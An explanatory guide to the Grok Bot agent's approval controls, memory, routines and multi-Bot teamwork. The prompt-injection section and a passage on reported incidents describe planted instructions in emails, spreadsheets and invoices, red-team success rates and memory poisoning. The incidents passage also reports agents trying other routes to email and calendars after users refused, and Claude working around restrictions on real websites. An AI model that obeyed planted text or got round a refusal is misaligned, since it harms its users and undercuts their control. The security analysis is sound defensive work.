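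A card from work the user started in a chat has no time limit, but it closes if the user sends a new message instead of answering. A card from background work, such as a routine or an incoming message, expires after 30 minutes. An edition of xAI's documentation from around October 2026 gave this limit as about 10 minutes. When a card expires, the Bot doesn't act. For example, if a routine proposes a budget change at 3 a.m. and nobody answers in time, the budget stays the same and the user has to ask the Bot to try again.

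xAI's troubleshooting guide suggests that users avoid missing cards by turning on notifications and choosing "Always allow" for trusted actions. Its guide for administrators recommends "Allow once" for anything that involves accounts, money or shared resources. "Allow once" seems better for an advertising budget, even if some overnight changes have to wait for approval.

In a group chat with several people, only the person whose message the Bot is answering can approve a request, and the approval card doesn't offer Always allow, according to xAI's description of 23 November. This newer description is probably right, but on 12 November SpaceXAI's *Message and collaborate* said that approval requests didn't appear in groups at all.

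### Which rule wins

Grok Bot's built-in safety checks apply whatever rules the user sets. An Ask first rule overrides everything except those checks. An Allow automatically rule takes effect only if Auto Review finds no other reason to stop the action.

If a user presses Always allow on a card for replying to a client but also has a rule to ask before sending any external email, the Bot will still stop for approval before each reply, because both rules match and Ask first takes precedence. When a Bot keeps asking for no obvious reason, a rule like this may be the cause.

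Companies on the Enterprise plan can add team rules, which members can't edit or delete. A member's own rules apply on top and can only make the checks stricter. If the team requires approval for payments, no member can waive it with an Allow rule.

A user can have up to 20 rules of each kind, each up to 1,000 characters long. If 20 Allow rules are already saved, pressing Always allow replaces the oldest one. This is fairly harmless, since losing an Allow rule can only lead to more cards. In the October edition, each desktop had its own set of rules, so a user who moved to another machine had to write them again. By November, Grok Bot saved the rules to the user's account.

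xAI recommends narrow rules. Its example of a safe Allow rule covers `git status`, a command that only reports which project files have changed, in one named folder. Its example of a bad one is "allow everything in the browser", because websites change and a browser can do almost anything.

Narrowly worded Ask first rules can miss related actions, though. The rule above covers changing a campaign's budget, but it's unclear whether it would also make a Bot ask before pausing the campaign, which changes how much the company spends without changing the budget field. The rule is written in ordinary English, and the review model presumably interprets it. A user who cares about pausing would be safer writing a separate rule for it.

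### What Auto Review doesn't check

Users can switch Auto Review off. A Bot then runs actions on the hosted computer without checking them first, and the user's custom rules, including Ask first rules, stop working. Administrators can prevent this by enforcing Auto Review, but only on the Enterprise plan, and enforcement was off by default as of 12 November. Team rules stop applying if an administrator turns enforcement off.

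In some chats, nobody can answer a shared Team Bot's approval card. According to xAI, Team Bots run in those chats without Auto Review unless the administrator has enforced it. A company that uses Team Bots for anything sensitive has a good reason to turn enforcement on.

Even when Auto Review is on, it doesn't check some actions, including most settings changes and anything a Bot writes to its own memory. According to SpaceXAI, a Bot decides what to remember without asking first, and doesn't always mention it. A misunderstanding or a false claim from a web page could therefore enter a Bot's memory unnoticed and affect its later work. Auto Review would still check the actions that followed, but it might not recognise that they were based on something false.

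### Payments

A Bot can pay with a card saved in Vault without asking for approval each time. As of 23 November, xAI advised users who wanted to approve every payment not to save their card. They can instead enter it in a Secure Form when a Bot needs it and leave the save box unchecked. An "Ask first" rule for purchases should also make the Bot ask for approval, but only if Auto Review is on and recognises the purchase.

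When a user shopping through the chat picks a product that a Bot has found, the Bot sends an order card with the shop, the items, the delivery address, the payment method and the total. Only the Bot's owner can press the pay button, and the Bot doesn't place the order until they do. The documentation doesn't make clear when a purchase gets an order card and when a Bot can fill in a saved card at a website's checkout, so users may not always see one.

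A separate digital wallet is probably the safest of these options. Stripe says its Link wallet for agents helps power payments for Grok Bot. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a design in which Link notifies the user, who must approve each spending request before the agent receives anything to pay with. Link can then issue a single-use card number and restrict it to an amount, a currency and a shop. A Bot that someone has misled can't skip this approval, because it happens outside Grok Bot. Stripe was planning to let users set spending limits and allow some payments without approval, which would make Link more convenient but remove part of this protection.

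### Email and other messages

When a Bot writes from the user's own Gmail, Outlook or Slack account, it prepares a draft by default. The user can edit the text and recipients before pressing Send. As of 12 November, the user could switch drafts off for a particular Bot, which would then send messages directly, subject to Auto Review.

The rules are different for email from the Bots' own address, which ends in `mail.grokbot.com`:

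- If the user asks for an email in chat, it goes out as soon as Auto Review allows it.
- If the email comes from a routine, an incoming message or other background work, it waits as a draft until the user presses Send. The user can't switch this off.
- A forwarded email always waits for approval, and so does one with an attachment that Auto Review can't fully read.

The rules for the Bot's own email address are therefore stricter for background work but arguably looser for an email the user has just requested, which the Bot may send without showing the user the final text. A user who wants to see the text first can ask for a draft.

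The compulsory draft makes sense because anyone can write to the address. Without it, a stranger's email could start a routine that sends private information back, with no person involved. xAI also sets other limits, and new mail doesn't wake a Bot unless the user has set up a routine for it. By default, such a routine runs only if the sender passes standard checks against forged addresses. A first email to a new contact can go to only one person at a time. On company accounts, the whole feature was off by default as of 12 November.

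A Bot also asks for confirmation before it makes a phone call. It can call a business in the United States, for example to book a table, but it first shows the user whom it will call and waits for the user to choose "Call" or "Cancel".

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions for an AI agent into something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. The agent may then follow them as though they came from its user, so an attacker may only need to send a message to an inbox the agent reads.

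The attack works because a language model takes in the user's request and the outside content together, as text. A person who reads "forward this invoice to the following address" in a supplier's email knows that the supplier wrote it. A model has to infer who wrote each passage and whether that person has any authority, and sometimes gets this wrong. Bots are attractive targets because they read a lot of outside material while signed in to useful accounts.

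Grok Bot labels outside content as untrusted before the model sees it. Auto Review also compares actions with what the user asked for, and text from an email or website doesn't count as a request. If the campaign Bot found a note in the agency's spreadsheet telling it to triple the budget, the Bot's model should ignore the note. If the model didn't, Auto Review should detect that the user never asked for the increase.

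Both of those defences depend on a model's judgement, unlike others such as approval cards, limits on which websites the computer can reach, and the separation between users' machines. The separation protects other customers when a Bot goes wrong, but not the Bot's own user. Only Enterprise customers can restrict websites, and they can also use their own security software to screen what reaches the model. For an individual user, the approval card therefore matters most. xAI says its controls "reduce, but do not eliminate" the risk, and gives this as a reason to require approval for important actions.

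*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 864 cases with planted instructions, using a virtual machine and copies of web services. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the attacker's goal in 42.9% of cases. OpenAI's Operator had the lowest rate, 7.6%. Most of the tests took the agent directly to the planted text, so the rates measure how often attacks succeed once an agent encounters them. Some agents tried to follow the planted instructions far more often than they succeeded, because they weren't good enough at using a computer. A more capable agent that tried as often would do more harm.

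Those models are now old, and defences have improved. Before releasing its Chrome extension in August 2025, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks worked 23.6% of the time without its safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a different, harder browser test, and still considered that a meaningful risk. The documentation gives no comparable figure for Grok Bot, so people outside the company can't tell how it compares.

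### How carefully do people read approvals?

An approval card helps only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But someone who approves nearly every request can easily press "Allow" on a harmful one out of habit.

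Anthropic responded with a system much like Auto Review, in which a second model approves routine actions and stops suspicious ones. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The second sample is small, and Auto Review may do better or worse. Still, the results suggest that a review model can remove most of the pointless interruptions while letting through a worrying share of the actions it is meant to stop.

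For Grok Bot users, this is an argument for setting only a few Ask first rules, such as for moving money or sending messages outside the company. Users will probably stop reading the cards if they get one for every email, which makes them more likely to miss a wrong figure.

### Reported incidents and security tests

Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reported on 7 October that Grok Bot had exposed the bank balances and spending of Shane Mac, a chief executive, in his company's Slack. The leak happened after his agents shared one cloud computer. The documentation warns of this danger when it tells users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary. Such a leak requires only one Bot with access to private information and another that posts where colleagues can read it, even if there is no attacker.

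Researchers at the cybersecurity company Profero found eight weaknesses that could let hackers remotely take over a user's working environment and steal sensitive information, according to וואלה's *סכנה* (2026) ("Danger"), an Israeli news article from 9 November. This is serious if correct, because the hosted computer holds the user's files and signed-in sessions. The finding is about what attackers could do, not an actual attack on a customer.

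Other reports from the same months concern different products. In August, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) described a prompt injection that made the Grok chat assistant leak users' data. *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) reported that a flaw in the coding agent Grok Build exposed data from thousands of users, including Grok Bot's maker.

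The criticism most relevant to approvals came from Ido Hoorvitch, a researcher at NewCore. According to Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026), he raised concerns that Grok Bot carries out unapproved actions in the background. The article's full headline adds that it does so "by design". By the company's own account, this is partly true, since most actions run without an approval card. An unapproved action is a failure only if the user had forbidden it or had reason to expect Grok Bot to ask first.

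On 23 November, קאהאן (2026), in *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* ("Three Israeli studies, a string of failures"), described AI agents that tried to reach email and calendars even after users had refused. The article covers several Grok products, and this part may refer to Hoorvitch's work. If it concerns Grok Bot, the behaviour conflicts with what Deny is supposed to do. Deny may apply to a particular action, while a Bot often has two routes to the same service. A Bot that couldn't use the calendar connector might then try the calendar's website. This is only a guess, but to the user, the Bot would appear to be ignoring a refusal.

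The October edition of the documentation described Deny only as blocking an action. The edition dated 23 November, the day the Israeli article came out, added that the Bot won't try the action again until the user sends another message. It's unclear whether the company changed the product or only the description, or whether the change was related to the researchers.

Agents from other companies have behaved similarly. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Although the report did not concern Grok Bot, it makes the claims about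 Grok Bot more believable, especially as Grok Bot very likely uses one of Anthropic's models for some of its work. An agent can try to get around a refusal without an attacker misleading it, so defences that look for outside instructions won't necessarily catch this behaviour.

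## How does a Bot remember, and how does it start work without a prompt?

A Bot keeps notes about its user and its past work. It can start a job on a schedule or after an event. Since autumn 2026, it can also spot something useful to do and offer to do it. According to SpaceXAI's design essay of 3 September, the designers wanted an agent that outlasts any one conversation and can be responsible for a job, and they thought the usual chat interface was a poor fit for that.

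### A list of Bots instead of a list of chats

AI products use many concepts, such as sessions, context windows, system prompts, projects and automations. The designers kept only the five they thought users need: Bots, chats, prompts, tools and artifacts.

An agent that reviews a company's customer accounts every week is a *Bot*, with its own identity and memory. The user talks to it in a *chat*, and any instruction or background information is a *prompt*. The Bot looks things up and acts through *tools*, such as a CRM connector or the browser. The list of at-risk customers it produces is an *artifact*, a term that covers any lasting output, including documents and code. The designers treat skills and routines as prompts, so neither is a separate category. A skill is a prompt the user has saved, and a routine is a prompt that a schedule or an event sets off.

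Most chatbots list past conversations in their sidebar. Grok Bot's designers argue that people treat these as disposable and rarely go back beyond the latest five, though they give no figures. Separate conversations work for one-off questions, but not for an agent that should remember last week's work and carry on with it. Grok Bot's sidebar therefore lists Bots, and clicking on one reopens the same conversation each time.

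In the essay's mock-up, each Bot's latest message appears beside its name, so the user can see each job's status without opening anything. One Bot needs approval for a slide deck, and another has collected 14 receipts but is still missing one for an Uber ride.

The drawback is that one conversation can fill up with months of unrelated work. SpaceXAI advises users to start a thread or a new Bot when a chat has turned into a different long-term job. An account can have roughly 50 Bots.

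### What the avatar shows

Each Bot's avatar is a small cartoon character whose movements show whether the Bot is idle, thinking, working, waiting, blocked or done. The character looks calm at rest, reacts when a task arrives, and moves differently when the Bot needs help. With a separate indicator for each state, users would have had to learn what each one meant.

The characters also had to be easy to tell apart at sidebar size. Watercolour and clay styles had too much detail, while simpler styles made the characters look interchangeable. The designers settled on plain shapes with expressive eyes and varied the accessories. The face may come from an earlier experiment. In a post quoted on Michael Tsai's blog, John Bai wrote that the original Grok Bot began as an exploration of an "ambient computer assistant" and that he had wanted to give it an expressive face.

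The designers also had to decide how much of a Bot's activity to show. Users couldn't tell from three animated dots whether the Bot was working or stuck, but a short line about the current step made them want to see every step. User research suggested that people mostly wanted to know that the Bot wasn't stuck or doing the wrong thing. The designers therefore made the avatar move to show that the Bot is active, and users can hover over it to see the current step.

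A moving avatar shows users that a Bot is active, but not whether it is doing the right work, which they also wanted to know. The avatar would move the same way if the Bot were updating the wrong customer's record.

### Should users watch the computer?

The designers faced a similar choice with the hosted computer, and tried four layouts.

| Layout | What the designers found |
|---|---|
| Floating window | Easy to reach, but covered the conversation |
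| Side by side with the chat | Kept the work visible and encouraged users to watch it |
| Pop-up over the app | Easy to check, but made the Bot's workspace feel like an interruption |
| Full screen | Plenty of room, but no conversation |

Users started supervising the computer when it was displayed prominently, so the designers kept three levels of access: an icon that turns purple while the computer is active, a side panel, and a full-screen view for taking over.

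There is a good case for keeping the computer in the background. A user who watches a Bot fill in forms saves little time, and can't follow four screens at once or watch a routine that runs overnight. Watching is also unreliable because, as Copes points out, a click can look fine on screen even when the server rejects it. Opening the finished record is quicker and tells the user more.

But some mistakes are hard to reverse, even when they would have been easy to stop. A user who sees a Bot open the wrong customer's page can step in before it changes anything, but telling the Bot to stop later won't undo what it has already done. Approval cards catch some of these mistakes, though most actions run without one.

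A hidden computer also makes it easier to stop checking a Bot's work altogether. In SpaceXAI's launch post, a sales employee says they showed Grok Bot a workflow once and now "fully trust it to run forever". They had used it for perhaps six weeks, which is too short to justify that much trust. They attribute their higher efficiency to no longer verifying or reviewing the work.

The essay treats supervision as a burden and gives no data on whether users who watched caught more mistakes. Without that data, it is probably best to watch a Bot the first time it does a job and check its results after that. Copes asks his Bots to save links, screenshots, timestamps and confirmation numbers as they work, so he has something to check. According to SpaceXAI, as of 12 November 2026 the chat also showed a Bot's tool activity and computer use alongside its messages.

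### What a Bot remembers

According to SpaceXAI, as of 12 November a Bot saved the user's preferences, rules the user had asked it to keep, facts about the user, and a dated log of their work together. It also kept summaries so it could continue in its role without rereading every old message.

The Bot has to work out which instructions are meant to last. "Draft follow-ups for these twelve accounts" is a single task, while "From now on, never send external messages without approval" is a permanent rule. Because the Bot decides what to save, users should ask it to remember anything important.

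Personal Bots used to have a written job description that the user could edit. SpaceXAI has removed it, so users now describe the job in chat and ask the Bot to remember it. There is also no screen that lists a personal Bot's memories. The user has to ask, "What do you remember about me?", and can then correct an entry or tell the Bot to forget it. A language model writes the answer and could leave something out, so the user can't be sure of having seen everything the Bot has saved.

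Each Bot has its own memory, but all of a user's Bots share a few facts, such as the user's name and time zone. The designers kept memories separate so that each Bot would get the information relevant to its work. A legal Bot may need the history of a dispute and a finance Bot may need years of accounts, but neither has much use for the other's notes.

Routines also belong to individual Bots, because each routine is part of a particular job. Tools and skills belong to the account, because many Bots need to browse the web or send email. On a team, a user can also save a skill for one Bot only. Duplicating a Bot on an iPhone copies its enabled skills and routines but not its memory, which suits someone who wants the same job done for another region.

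Each Bot has its own memory, but information given to one Bot can reach the others. Bots can pass it on in messages and shared files, and they all use the same hosted computer. A Bot in a group chat can also repeat something the user told it privately.

### Do long-lived agents get worse?

The investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *Mary, Mary, quite contrary, how long do your agents live?*, argues that products like Grok Bot tempt people to keep conversations open for far too long. He makes four main points:

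- **Attention declines.** Models can find a single fact in a long document, but Tunguz says their memory gets worse as it grows. He cites *Not All Needles Are Found* by Ebrahimzadeh and Salili and *Context rot* by Hong and colleagues.
- **Temporary instructions become permanent.** A user with a cold in March asks the agent to cancel morning meetings, and in November it is still avoiding mornings.
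- **Attacks can lie dormant.** A malicious email could plant an instruction that takes effect months later. His source is *Sleeper Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*.
- **Rules disappear.** When a conversation gets too long, software often compresses the older parts. According to Tunguz, Chen's *Governance Decay* found that this dropped standing rules in 30–59% of episodes.

His solution is to end the main assistant's conversation every night. Before the conversation ends, the assistant saves lasting preferences to a file, which the next day's assistant reads. Separate helpers do the jobs, and each exists for about thirty seconds.

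Grok Bot saves preferences and summaries as it works, so a Bot doesn't depend on its whole chat history. A rule stored in memory should still apply after the software compresses old messages, provided the Bot reads that memory before it acts. However, Grok Bot doesn't start a fresh conversation each day, and the length of a chat still seems to matter. Copes recommends giving recurring work to a new Bot instead of one with a long planning chat, so that it has less to read on each run.

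Summaries help less with wrong or malicious information. A dated log might help a Bot recognise that the cold was months ago, but only if the Bot checks the date. If the Bot has saved "no morning meetings" as a preference, shortening the conversation won't remove it.

Tunguz's own solution has the same weakness, because a planted instruction could survive in the preferences file that carries information from one day to the next. A nightly reset also wouldn't sign the agent out of the user's inbox, and it could lose useful details from work that takes weeks, such as a legal dispute, unless the assistant saved them. His argument is a good reason to keep conversations focused and check what a Bot remembers, but it doesn't show that every agent should be reset every night.

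### From a demonstration to a routine

Suppose an office manager checks a supplier's portal every morning and copies late orders into a spreadsheet. With Grok Bot's "Teach a task" feature, the manager can show the Bot how to do this instead of writing out the steps. The manager opens the Bot's chat and its computer view, chooses "Teach a task", describes the result, and does the job once in the browser. According to SpaceXAI's *Skills and routines*, updated on 19 November, a recording can last up to ten minutes and does not include microphone audio. It captures what is on screen, so passwords should not be visible during recording.

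The Bot then turns the recording into a draft skill, which will probably be incomplete. If three orders were late that morning, the recording doesn't show what to do when none are. It also doesn't show how to spot an out-of-date page, which of two company accounts to use, or which button the Bot must never press. Copes lists gaps like these and recommends filling them with written rules.

The manager adds the missing rules and tries the skill on another day's orders. If that works, the manager can ask the Bot to run it every weekday at 8:00 and post the list in the chat without contacting any suppliers. The manager should also tell the Bot how to handle failures. For example, if the portal is down, the Bot should report the problem and not reuse yesterday's data.

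The Bot turns this request into a routine. The manager should then open the routine and check its schedule and time zone, in case the Bot misunderstood. A daily 8:00 routine created at 8:05 won't run until the next day. Some routines have a "Test" button that runs them immediately, but the test does real work, so testing this routine would change the real spreadsheet.

SpaceXAI was still rolling out "Teach a task" gradually in mid-November. Users without it can do the job with a Bot in chat and ask it to save the method. Copes did this with Blog Pulse, a Bot that reviews his website every day. He had it do the review once, saved the method as a skill, and tested the routine at 10:01 so he could watch. He then moved it to 8:00, because his posts go live shortly after 7:00.

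The next morning, Blog Pulse found the day's posts and checked the live pages and the site's feed. It couldn't get into his analytics account, so it marked those figures as unverified, as he had told it to do when a source was missing. This was one run of a job that mostly involved reading, but it shows why it's useful to tell a Bot what to do when something fails.

The documentation recommends making a task reliable before saving it as a skill, and automating it last. SpaceXAI's launch post made the process sound much quicker, with the Bot watching the steps, saving them as a routine and running it alone next time. The documentation's advice is better, especially for a job that changes records or sends messages.

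### Schedules and events

As of 19 November, a routine could start in any of these ways. The examples come from the documentation and the design essay, except the last two, which are illustrations.

| What starts the routine | Example |
|---|---|
| Schedule | Every weekday at 8:00, check which customers might leave |
| Slack | A message in a support channel has a ticket link and the words "needs repro" |
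| GitHub, where programmers share code | Automatic checks fail on a proposed change |
| Linear, a task tracker | Someone creates an issue |
| Sentry or PagerDuty, which report software faults | An incident begins |
| Email to the Bots' own address | A supplier sends an invoice |
| Webhook, a web address that other programs can call | A company's booking system reports a cancellation |

A version of the same page from about August named only Slack and GitHub as examples of event sources. Some of the others may have existed by then or been added soon after, since the design essay listed webhooks as a trigger on 3 September.

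Events are usually better triggers when the Bot only has work to do after something changes. A schedule suits jobs that check for something that didn't happen, such as a blog post that failed to appear. But schedules can be wasteful. Copes repeats a calculation that a routine set for every 15 minutes runs 96 times a day, and each run uses part of the user's allowance.

Broad event triggers can be worse. A routine that starts on every message in a busy Slack channel could use a week's allowance in a day, and each irrelevant message is another chance for the Bot to do something unwanted. In SpaceXAI's support example, the Bot acts only when a message has both the link and the phrase. It then tries to reproduce the fault in a test version of the software, and needs approval before posting anything to Slack.

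Each routine can run up to 200 times an hour, and all of a user's routines together can run up to 300 times. Scheduled runs must be at least five minutes apart, so a routine on a simple schedule stays well below its limit, but one triggered by frequent events can get near it. In November, some runs failed because of a separate limit that all Grok Bot customers shared. SpaceXAI was working on a fix, but Grok Bot didn't retry those runs automatically.

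A missed run can be hard to notice because, according to Copes, a Bot now stays quiet when a run has nothing to report. For an important check, it makes sense to ask for a short message after every run. If the user has been away for a long time, Grok Bot may also ask whether to keep routines running, and may pause them if nobody answers, so it helps to watch for that question during a long holiday.

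### When the Bot suggests the work

A user still has to think of a routine before a Bot can run it. *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (SpaceXAI, 2026) announced Bots that recognise work and offer to take it on, follow up on unfinished tasks, and anticipate what a team will need next. For example, a Bot might notice that a client hasn't replied to a proposal and offer to write a reminder.

Much of this existed before version 1.0. SpaceXAI's August launch post described Bots that followed up on dropped threads and would become more proactive over time. By 30 September, the app was asking Copes to choose a primary Bot, which handles everyday requests and checks in without being asked. An update on 2 October let the primary Bot identify work and offer to do it. In one example Copes cites, it found that a reservation needed updating and messaged its user. Version 1.0 seems to have extended this behaviour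 to Bots more generally, including those that a team shares.

The release date of version 1.0 is uncertain. SpaceXAI's announcement is dated 2 November, but TMTPost's *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干* ("Grok Bot gets a big upgrade, and AI colleagues start grabbing work") reported on 12 November that the version had come out early that morning. Copes cites a 4 November changelog entry for version 0.78.5, which fits the later date better. The company may have dated the page before it released the software.

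The announcement is also ambiguous about how much a Bot can do before anyone agrees. Its subtitle describes Bots that "take on work without being asked", while the text below describes Bots that *offer* to take it on. The difference matters for Auto Review, which can check a Bot's actions against a clear request if the user has accepted an offer. If the Bot starts on its own, there may be only old instructions to go on, and it's unclear how Auto Review handles that.

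Users can set their own limit by telling the primary Bot to ask before it publishes, sends or deletes anything, as Copes does in his sample instructions. Asking first also lets the user catch a wrong or outdated memory. For example, a Bot might offer in November to cancel a morning meeting because it remembers that the user had a cold in March. The user can then refuse and correct it, but if the Bot had canceled without asking, they might not have found out until someone asked why they weren't there.

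## How do several Bots, and several people, work together?

A user's Bots can message each other, join a group chat, and use files that another Bot has left on the hosted computer. Since 28 September 2026, several people have also been able to share one Bot. Sharing saves a lot of copying and explaining, but it can spread mistakes or private files further than anyone intended.

### How Bots pass work to each other

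One Bot can send a direct message to another, which wakes up, does the job and can reply later. The first Bot can carry on while it waits. The user's chat shows that the exchange took place. In a mock-up from SpaceXAI's design essay, a Bot has asked three others for a status update, and the chat records the six messages in one line that the user can open to see more.

A group chat suits a job with several stages. The user adds the Bots, describes the result they want and says who does what. If a message names nobody, the Bots decide among themselves who should answer. SpaceXAI recommends giving each stage one owner, because Bots given the same work in parallel tend to duplicate it. In its sample request, a researcher gathers sources, a writer turns them into a draft, and a reviewer lists only the problems serious enough to block publication.

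| Route | What passes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | Text, and images if the other Bot needs to see them | The sender leaves out something important |
| Group chat | Messages that every Bot in the group can read | Handoffs between Bots are text-only, so a Bot may work from a description of an image |
| Thread | Feedback on one result or request | Another Bot may not realise that a correction also affects its work |
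| Shared file | Anything saved on the hosted computer | A Bot may open an old version, or change a file that another Bot still needs |

A group chat may not be a complete record of a job. As of 12 November 2026, a Bot in a group could also message the user privately or hand work to another Bot directly, and those messages appeared only in the Bots' own chats. Users can tell their Bots to keep replies in the group. They can also tell Bots not to message each other, but no setting blocks those messages. Every reply counts towards the user's allowance, including replies from one Bot to another.

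In September, SpaceXAI said the limits were roughly 50 Bots per account and six per group chat. The group limit still applied on 12 November, but the account limit may have changed since September.

### The chief of staff

A user with ten Bots could spend much of the day checking on them. Some early users solved this by making a "chief of staff", a Bot that takes general instructions, divides the work among specialists and reports back. SpaceXAI said at launch that its own employees often worked this way, with specialists for areas such as email, expenses and recruiting.

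The designers considered dashboards, assignment boards and explicit handoff controls, but decided each would give the user more to coordinate. By November, the app included the chief of staff as a standard role called the primary Bot, which coordinates the user's other Bots. A Team Bot can't fill this role.

In SpaceXAI's example, a user asks the chief of staff how a campaign is going. One Bot has collected the week's sign-up figures, another has used them to write the campaign, and a third has compared the draft with the spreadsheet and the brand guidelines. The chief of staff tells the user that the campaign is ready for review.

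The user reads one message instead of three, but that message summarizes what other Bots have reported. If the fact-checking Bot skipped a page, the chief of staff's summary may not show it. For anything important, the user should also open the draft and the spreadsheet.

*A Guide to Grok Bot* (Harsh, 2026) describes a more ambitious trial from the first days of the beta. Harsh wrote it for Composio, which sells the connector service he used in the trial, so he had a reason to be enthusiastic. He created Bots modelled on the staff of a real company and asked them to plan the launch of a report comparing coding agents. The Bots divided up the work. One noticed that Slack and Linear weren't connected and asked him to connect them, while others carried on in parallel. The work stopped partway through when he hit his weekly usage limit.

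The trial shows that Bots could split up a loosely worded job, but not that they could finish it or produce a good result. Harsh suggests having Bots record each task's owner and status in a task tracker, an idea he took from another user, Nate Herk. The tracker would also make it easier to resume a job that stopped halfway.

### Three invoices, two Bots and one person

SpaceXAI's product page gives an example set in Slack. Invoice Bot says that three invoices have arrived and asks AP Bot (AP stands for "accounts payable") to check them against the purchase orders, which record what the company agreed to buy. AP Bot finds that two match and flags the third for a colleague called Alex, who agrees to look at it.

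Suppose the third invoice is for 50 lamps at $30 each, or $1,500 in total, but the price on the purchase order is $28 each, or $1,400 in total. Here is what each participant would need to pass on.

| Step | Context passed on | How an error could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice Bot reads the invoices | Supplier, order number, quantities and prices, with a link to each invoice | AP Bot starts from a misread price or order number |
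| AP Bot checks the purchase orders | Two matches, one difference of $100, and links to the records | AP Bot uses the wrong order, or an old version of it |
| Alex decides what to do | Pay, query the price or reject the invoice | Alex relies on AP Bot's explanation without opening the invoice |

The most dangerous error here is a false match. If Invoice Bot misread the price as $28 and passed on a total of $1,400, AP Bot would find that all three invoices matched. Alex would never hear about the third one, so having a person at the end of the chain wouldn't help.

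AP Bot should therefore open the original invoice itself, because otherwise it is only checking Invoice Bot's message. Both Bots could still misread the same blurry scan, especially if they use the same language model. Alex could check a few of the matched invoices each week for anything the Bots missed.

Matching the amounts also wouldn't catch a fraudster who copied a real order and changed the bank account. The company would need a separate rule that any new bank details go to a person. An invoice could also contain a prompt injection. If Invoice Bot repeated the planted instruction in its own message, AP Bot might be more likely to follow it than if it came directly from a stranger's invoice. It's unclear whether Grok Bot's label for untrusted content stays attached when one Bot passes that content to another.

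### Sharing one Bot with a team

Before Team Bots, a user could share a template, which gave a colleague a separate copy of a Bot. The copy included the Bot's skills and routines, but not its computer, logins or conversations. A Team Bot is a single Bot, so when its owner corrects an instruction, everyone gets the correction, though a bad instruction would spread just as easily. *Your next sales teammate should be a Grok Bot* (Wang, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) gives shared corrections as a reason SpaceXAI's sales team began building shared Bots after individual salespeople had each made their own.

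SpaceXAI's *Team Bots* (2026) lists four things that a Team Bot brings together:

- **Context:** files, instructions and skills, such as a brand guide or a procedure for approving discounts.
- **Connectors:** links to services such as Salesforce or GitHub, which each person can connect or the team can set up for everyone.
- **Credentials:** keys for services that have no ready-made connector.
- **Memories:** what the Bot learns about its job, plus separate notes about its work with each person.

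According to Digital Matters' *What Are Grok Team Bots?* (2026), Team Bots launched as a public beta on Cursor's Teams and Enterprise plans. In early October, an owner could store up to 25 credentials, and each text file could have up to 256,000 characters. At that time, only the owner could change the Bot's setup, but by about 20 October, members with the Manager role could also add credentials, apps and files.

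Each member has a private chat with the Bot, and neither the owner nor the Managers can read that chat. A Team Bot can learn something in one person's chat that would be useful to everyone. According to SpaceXAI, as of 12 November the owner or a Manager had to approve what the Bot learned from teammates before it became shared knowledge. That should catch some mistakes, such as one salesperson's habit becoming a rule for the whole department. SpaceXAI says the Bot doesn't save personal information about a member for the rest of the team.

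A Team Bot works on different computers in private and in shared conversations. This was the arrangement on 12 November, according to SpaceXAI.

| Where someone talks to the Bot | Computer it uses | Whose usage it counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Private chat in the app, or a one-to-one Slack message | Usually that person's own hosted computer | That person's |
| Slack channel, thread or group message, or a group chat | A computer that belongs to the Team Bot | Not stated in the same guide, except for people outside the team, whose replies count towards the team's usage |

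In a private chat, the Bot uses the member's connected accounts, but asks first. According to Digital Matters, if a connector requires a personal sign-in, the Bot acts as whoever is talking to it. Two salespeople could ask for the same customer's record and get different answers because Salesforce gives them different rights. If the owner set up the connector with a shared key instead, both would get the same access.

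Digital Matters also points out that a careless or malicious instruction from a Team Bot's owner could lead the Bot to misuse a member's email and other accounts. In a private chat, the owner's instructions run on the member's hosted computer, where the browser may be signed in to those accounts. Members should therefore find out who owns a Team Bot and what it does before giving it work.

In a Slack channel, the Bot's separate computer keeps members' browser sessions out of the conversation. This design is sensible given the Slack leak that Ancell reported, but it doesn't protect anything that someone has added to the Team Bot itself.

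### Who can reach the owner's secrets and files?

SpaceXAI says that any credentials, apps and files that the owner or a Manager adds to the Bot are available in every teammate's chat. For example, if a finance manager adds a spreadsheet of salaries so that the Bot can answer questions about budgets, a colleague could ask the Bot what someone else earns. An instruction to keep salaries confidential would help only if the Bot followed it every time.

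Credentials are riskier still, because a key that can edit the customer database, for example, lets every user of the Bot edit it, even those whose own accounts are read-only. The owner should use a key with only the permissions the job needs, and add only files that everyone with access to the Bot may see.

In Slack, that group can be larger than the team. As of 12 November, a setting that was on by default let people in the company's Slack workspace use some Team Bots without belonging to the Cursor team or linking an account. It applied to Bots shared with the whole organisation or, if the organisation had only one team, with that whole team. It excluded Slack guests and people from other companies in shared channels. SpaceXAI was still introducing the setting gradually, so an owner who checked in October may need to check again.

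### Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls

A Team Bot has its own name in Slack, and members can invite it to a channel as they would a colleague. Anyone there can then give it work and see its answers. In an illustration from SpaceXAI's announcement of version 1.0, Research Bot asks for some advertising ideas to incorporate customer feedback. It includes Copy Bot on the message, Copy Bot writes a first draft, and a person thanks it.

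A user can ask a personal Bot to hand work to another Bot in the app or in a private Slack message, but not in a channel. A Bot must be acting for one particular person to hand off work, and SpaceXAI treats a channel thread as belonging to nobody. A Team Bot can hand off work in a channel, where it acts for the person who mentioned it and can message that person's own Bots. In the invoice example, Invoice Bot tags AP Bot before any person has said anything, so it's unclear whom Invoice Bot is acting for.

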